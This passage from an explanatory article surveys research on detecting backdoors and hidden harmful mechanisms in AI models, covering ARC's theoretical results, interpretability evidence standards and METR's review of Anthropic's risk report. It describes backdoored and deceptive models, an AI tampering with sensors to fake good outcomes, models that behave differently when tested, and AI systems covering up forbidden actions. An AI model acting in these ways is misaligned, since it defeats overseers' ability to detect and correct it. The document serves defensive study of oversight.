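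With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the function class. The VC dimension measures how varied the functions in the class are, and for neural networks it is roughly the number of parameters. In a model with a trillion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one in a trillion inputs. This may be realistic for a hidden behaviour that survives training, because training would probably have removed a more frequent one.

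The winning strategy is to train several new models on random samples of the suspect model's answers and have them vote on the given input. The samples rarely include inputs that the backdoor affects, so the new models learn the original behaviour. If their vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

A defender with limited time can do the same for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues proved that such a defender can't do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits of moderate size, which can express about as much as neural networks. This result also depends on cryptographic assumptions.

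The result for decision trees is more encouraging. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Each question splits the random inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf after 30 questions receives about one input in a billion.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, and a backdoor changes its answers on at most one in 2⁶⁰ inputs. Call the trigger's depth d in the original tree and d* in the backdoored one. Any input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both trees also gets a changed answer, and such inputs make up at least one in 2^(d + d*) of all inputs. So d + d* must be at least 60, and the trigger must reach a depth of at least 30 in one of the trees. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting that deep in the original. The defender can therefore flag any input that gets that deep and will almost always be right.

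This defender doesn't need to know what the tree decides or what the backdoor is for. An examiner can therefore tell harmless computations from harmful ones in decision trees with random inputs. Nobody has found a comparable test for transformers, and Christiano and colleagues left open whether one exists even for shallow circuits.

### Networks that nobody designed to deceive

One reply to the negative theorems is that they require an adversary, whereas in ordinary training nobody is trying to hide anything. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* accepts that training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor. But trained networks are already hard for people to read, even though nobody designed them to be, so a weaker, accidental kind of concealment is much more plausible.

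The reply also makes some of the good news less reassuring. ARC is concerned about a model that behaves well until it sees signs that training is over. When it stopped behaving well would depend on its own reasoning, so the trigger wouldn't be random. Training new models to vote on the answer might not help either, because whatever produced this tendency in the first model could produce it in them too.

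Some cases involve a real adversary, such as when an examiner checks a model from an untrusted supplier. An attacker who can only corrupt part of the training data has less control than one who builds the whole model, a distinction reflected in the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

If the developer is honest, the examiner may have a record of the training, which is an important advantage. The attacker in the circuit theorem uses a secret key, and a defender with the key could easily find the backdoor. ARC suggests that a training record might help in a similar way.

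Two mechanisms can also be hard to tell apart when nobody has hidden anything. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. To test whether a number n is prime, Fermat's test picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. With a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 2, while 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves 8. Every prime passes for every a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each 1 less than a prime factor of 561.

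Someone who tried only random numbers would almost never find a composite number that passes the test, and might conclude that every number that passes is prime. If they then searched for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes, they might find an exception like 561. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions that lead to good camera footage might find ones that involve tampering.

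A better test shows that 561 isn't prime by repeatedly halving the exponent. 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. This means 67² also leaves 1, whereas for a prime n, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave 1. Such tests were unknown until the 1970s, and a system that had learned Fermat's test would have no obvious way to derive them from it.

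The post gives no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient test can tell apart. But it gives only about a 20% chance that such tests always exist in a form strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient test exists, interpretability can't provide one, however well someone understands the model in other respects.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Mechanistic anomaly detection first needs an explanation of the model's normal behaviour. ARC expects one to exist because of an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

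ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of bits to strings of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. About a million 30-bit strings (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. A random circuit should map roughly one in 1,024 of these, or about 1,024 in total, to an output that also ends in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of the 30-bit strings, the chance that it maps none of them to such an output is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

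Some circuits do have none, and for a simple reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns the ten zeros into ten ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with no such cases has a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and it meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with no such cases, some reasonably short explanation makes the program accept.
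- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

"Efficient" and "reasonably short" mean that the program's running time and the explanation's length grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the circuit. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. At 99%, the program can accept a few circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation is good evidence but not a proof.

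A trained language model is a similar coincidence, since it predicts text far better than a random network would. If the principle extends to such models, something in the model's structure explains this. An examiner faced with an unfamiliar pattern wouldn't have to understand the explanation, because a computer could check it and then use it to look for anomalies.

However, the conjecture is only that explanations exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them, and having one isn't enough to determine whether a new input follows it. ARC says it may lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in this sense if the conjecture is false.

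### ARC's work in 2026

Four years after Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, work on it has mostly been set aside. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. ARC is concentrating on a more measurable problem, estimating from a model's weights how often the model will do something catastrophic.

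A model might fail only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one in 10,000 inputs. If the conditions are independent, the failure occurs on one in a trillion inputs, so tests would almost never find it. An estimator that worked out each probability from the weights could multiply them to get this figure without seeing a failure. But if the conditions tend to occur together, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000, so the estimator has to account for any structure that connects them.

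ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights more efficiently than running it on random inputs, and has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, partly because cryptography suggests that extracting all of it from the finished weights could be infeasible. The group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

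The explanations would also be enormous. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by former ARC researcher Matolcsi, Christiano wrote that a model with a trillion parameters might need an explanation with roughly as many. No person could read an explanation that large, so an examiner would have to trust the program that used it.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computation has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano gives this less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

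### The pessimist's argument

The case that no practical procedure can always separate harmless from harmful computations rests on five premises, and each is open to objection.

1. *A harmful computation can look harmless from the outside.* People could make this much harder by adding independent sensors, having other AI systems search for weaknesses, and rejecting any plan that shows signs of tampering. ARC worries that this would be unstable if the most capable systems were always looking for a way around the sensors.

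2. *An examiner can't recognise harm in a pattern that nobody understands, and so can only check whether it is normal.* But an unfamiliar plan may contain familiar parts. If the sensors are too robust to fool by accident, a system that fools them probably has to aim at doing so, and an examiner might detect that aim even without following the rest of the plan.

3. *Many abnormal computations are harmless.* Comparing sensors might clear some of these, as with the shutter, and people could review the rest if there were few enough. One ARC researcher, replying to Matolcsi, still named false positives among the most serious problems with anomaly detection.

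4. *No efficient procedure can distinguish every pair of mechanisms.* The theorems support this only for backdoors that someone builds on purpose. Fermat's test looked like a natural example, but mathematicians eventually found a way to separate the primes from the exceptions.

5. *Ordinary training produces some of these indistinguishable pairs.* There is no known example. Training may also leave a record that makes the two mechanisms distinguishable, or give networks a structure that allows a shortcut, as decision trees do.

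The fifth premise seems the weakest. Without it, the argument rules out a procedure that works on every possible model, but not one that works on the models companies train. The optimistic case is also incomplete, because nobody has shown that trained networks never contain pairs of harmless and harmful computations that can't be told apart. Finding one pair that arose in ordinary training and that no known test could tell apart would support the pessimistic case more than another theorem about planted backdoors.

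## Stating how much has been verified

Even if no procedure works on every possible model, an examiner still has to report on the one at hand. A good report lets someone who wasn't there work out which claim the evidence supports and where nobody looked. It needs to state six things:

1. *The claim.* "Llama represents the months in a circle" and "Llama counts around that circle" are different claims, and only the first is true.
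2. *The inputs covered.* Llama did well on calendar questions, but badly once Feucht and colleagues reworded them to ask about a due date.
3. *The share of the computation explained.* A percentage also needs a stated total. Goodfire's figure for the share of neurons its model needed more than doubled once another group counted the shared expert.
4. *The tests passed.* A score means little without a baseline, such as the score the same method gets on a network with random weights.
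5. *The alternatives ruled out.* Researchers accepted the Clock as the method for modular addition until others described the Pizza and worked out which measurements would separate the two.
6. *What nobody examined.* Feucht and colleagues make clear that they did not analyse how Llama's later layers turn 14 into February.

A reader can check a report against the same list and assume the worst about any missing item. If the report doesn't give a range of inputs, the reader can assume that the claim covers only the inputs tested, and if it doesn't mention any rival explanations, that none has been ruled out.

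### What each kind of evidence supports

The table lists the main kinds of evidence alongside the four claims from the calendar example. The circuits row refers to an attribution graph before anyone has tested it by intervening on the model.

| Evidence | The output is right | The model represents a concept | A mechanism produces the output | Nothing else matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Limits the error rate on similar inputs | Weak, since different representations can give the same answers | Can rule out some mechanisms, such as a lookup table | No support |
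| Chain of thought | Lets a reader check the written steps | Suggestive | Suggestive, but may omit or misdescribe the cause | No support |
| Labelled units | No support | Good, if the label predicts activations on new inputs | Supplies hypotheses | No support |
| Circuits | No support | Some | A detailed hypothesis, usually for one prompt | Shows some of what is missing, as error terms |
| Translated activations | No support | Suggestive, and needs a second method | Supplies hypotheses | No support |
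| Interventions | No support | Good, and can show that the model uses the concept | Good, if the results match the proposed algorithm's predictions | Partial, if replacing everything else changes nothing |
| Proofs | Conclusive for an answer with a certificate | Only if someone can define the concept formally | Can guarantee that a circuit matches a small network over a region of inputs | Can cover any values the other parts take within a set range |

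Several kinds of evidence are stronger than one if they don't share a weakness. An activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder both start as copies of the model under study, so both may guess from the same background knowledge. It is better to confirm a description with evidence from outside the model, such as the faulty training examples that led to Claude's Russian answers.

### Rewriting an overstated finding

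In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay for general readers, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. He writes that a "located within" circuit makes the feature for Dallas activate one for Texas, and that another circuit then produces "Austin" from "Texas" and "capital".

That is a fair short summary, but it goes beyond the evidence. A more careful version would be:

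When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas before it answered "Austin". This representation affected the answer, since replacing it with one for California changed the output to "Sacramento". Some features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" directly. The researchers used a replacement network with an average reconstruction error of about 22%, and they did not explain why the model attended to the tokens it did.

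The new version drops "located within" because a question about a city in a state can't show that the model would use the same circuit for a question about a kidney in a body. To justify the phrase, researchers would have to find the same features active in many questions about one thing inside another, and inactive in questions about other relations. The new version also mentions the direct path from Dallas to Austin, which someone who read only the essay might assume didn't exist.

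Even the careful version doesn't show how typical the example is. Anthropic's published circuits come from the minority of prompts on which the method worked, so they overstate how much the method can explain.

### Finding a harmful mechanism and finding none

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism. OpenAI's researchers made a normal model give malicious answers by strengthening the toxic persona feature, and made misaligned models give fewer malicious answers by weakening it. That result would hold even if they understood nothing else about the models. Showing that a model contains no harmful mechanism would require them to account for everything in it that could produce harm.

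A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it usually catches hidden objectives when they exist. In Anthropic's test with the secretive version of Haiku, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded at most 15% of the time. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a search wrongly reports one in 1% of the models that don't. The table compares a search that catches 15% of hidden objectives with one that catches 99%.

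| Chance that the model has a hidden objective | Search catches 15% | Search catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10% | 10% |
| If the search finds one | 63% | 92% |
| If the search finds nothing | 8.7% | 0.11% |

With the weaker search, a finding multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 15, while finding nothing divides them by less than 1.2. With the stronger search, either result changes the odds by a factor of 99. Finding nothing is stronger evidence than a finding only when the search misses hidden objectives less often than it raises false alarms. This is hard to achieve because an examiner can test suspicious findings with interventions, which makes false alarms even rarer.

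Researchers have identified far too few of a model's features to rule out a harmful plan by reading their labels. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If a harmful plan depended on one of a billion concepts, and the researchers were equally likely to have found any of them, reading all 30 million labels would catch the plan about 3% of the time.

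Coverage of 99.9% could still be too low. Much of Llama-3.1-8B's calendar arithmetic depends on 28 of the model's 458,752 neurons. An examiner who had explained 99.9% of the neurons would have about 459 left, enough for 16 groups of that size. To leave fewer than 28, the examiner would have to explain more than 99.99%. Even a complete set of labels wouldn't rule out harmful behaviour, because harmless parts can combine to produce it, as in the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers.

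To measure how often a search misses something, researchers also need models whose secrets they already know. A miss rate measured on planted behaviours applies to unplanned ones only if both are about equally hard to find. The experiments with cake, Italian food and submarines give reason to doubt that they are.

If the explained part of a model worked well enough by itself, a company could run only that part, and the unexplained part would no longer matter. Today's replacement networks lose too much of the original model's ability for this to be practical. A harmful computation might also survive in the exact values of activations whose labels look harmless.

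### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case for this rating into eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the new models, and its assessment of those models. It judges that each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

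Four moderate arguments can support a strong conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason, but these four might. If Anthropic's assessments can't detect some kind of misalignment in the new models, they may have missed it in the earlier ones too, and the company's good experience with those models would be weaker evidence. Anthropic lists as limitations that the models could have more test awareness than it believes, and that some forms of misalignment could appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

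In October, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

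The reviewers agreed with the rating but did not agree that the evidence ruled out misalignment. This matters because limited capabilities provide less reason for confidence as models improve. A company that had relied on them would need new evidence for each more capable model, even if the rating stayed the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues state the limits of their review at the top, describing it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. The internal version contained examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

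METR had much more access when it reviewed another section in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders rarely have even this much to work with. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort checking such claims and more producing and publishing evidence. If an evaluator gives only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods, but METR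 did not publish the prompts or code it used.

### Full understanding or practical tools

Researchers disagree about how much they should try to verify. Amodei's essay set an ambitious target, a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a leading model, including deception and power-seeking. Training might produce these tendencies without anyone intending it, and a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it has them. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists.

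Amodei also thought time was short, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

That goal doesn't specify which problems count, how often a tool must find them or how many false alarms are acceptable, so people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it. On current evidence, it hasn't. In AuditBench, for example, the most successful tool found the hidden behaviour in 58% of audits, and it worked by prompting the model rather than examining its internals. Lindsey also judges that Anthropic's activation-reading monitors can't yet serve as a primary safeguard.

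Neel Nanda once shared the hope that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, but argued against it after Amodei's essay appeared. Nanda thinks people who make the case for interpretability rightly distrust a model's outputs but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers who find no deception can't easily show that they didn't miss it. Nanda expects neither interpretability nor studying outputs to be highly reliable against an AI much smarter than people without a breakthrough, which might come from large numbers of AI researchers.

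Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth doing as one of several imperfect defences. For example, if behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and a check of their activations independently misses 60%, only 18% get past both. Nanda considered chain-of-thought monitoring an easier first choice than interpretability, but that ranking is less certain now that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought has proved harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

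Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, took a similar position in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and that the team is especially suited to work on. The team also wants to measure its progress by experiment. For example, a method for detecting lies should catch them better than a simpler method does. Such tests help researchers notice early when an elegant explanation is useless, although success on a test task may not carry over to the problem it stands for, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

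A year later Anthropic's team made much the same change. Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how they interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. Meanwhile, the need for practical tools has grown. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team now concentrates on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research into how models think and how their training generalises.

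Others still aim for full understanding, including Cammarata and Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. That work suggests that circuits can be small enough to read and still pass strict tests, at least if developers train for it. Cammarata is optimistic because most neurons in ordinary models seem to have one main function, so these models may already be more readable than people assumed. AI agents can also write and test descriptions of more neurons than any human team could. But if Hilton is right that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, there may still be an enormous amount left to understand.

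Much of this dispute is about whether anyone needs to establish the fourth claim, that nothing else in the model matters. Practical tools can show that a model represents something, or that a particular mechanism caused a failure, and researchers can find out within months whether the tools work. But even a very good collection of these tools would not show what the rest of the model does. They may be enough for a company that has other defences in place and can accept some chance of missing a dangerous mechanism. If the company needs to rule such a mechanism out, it will need something close to the full account that Gao and Cammarata are seeking, or a proof that serves the same purpose.
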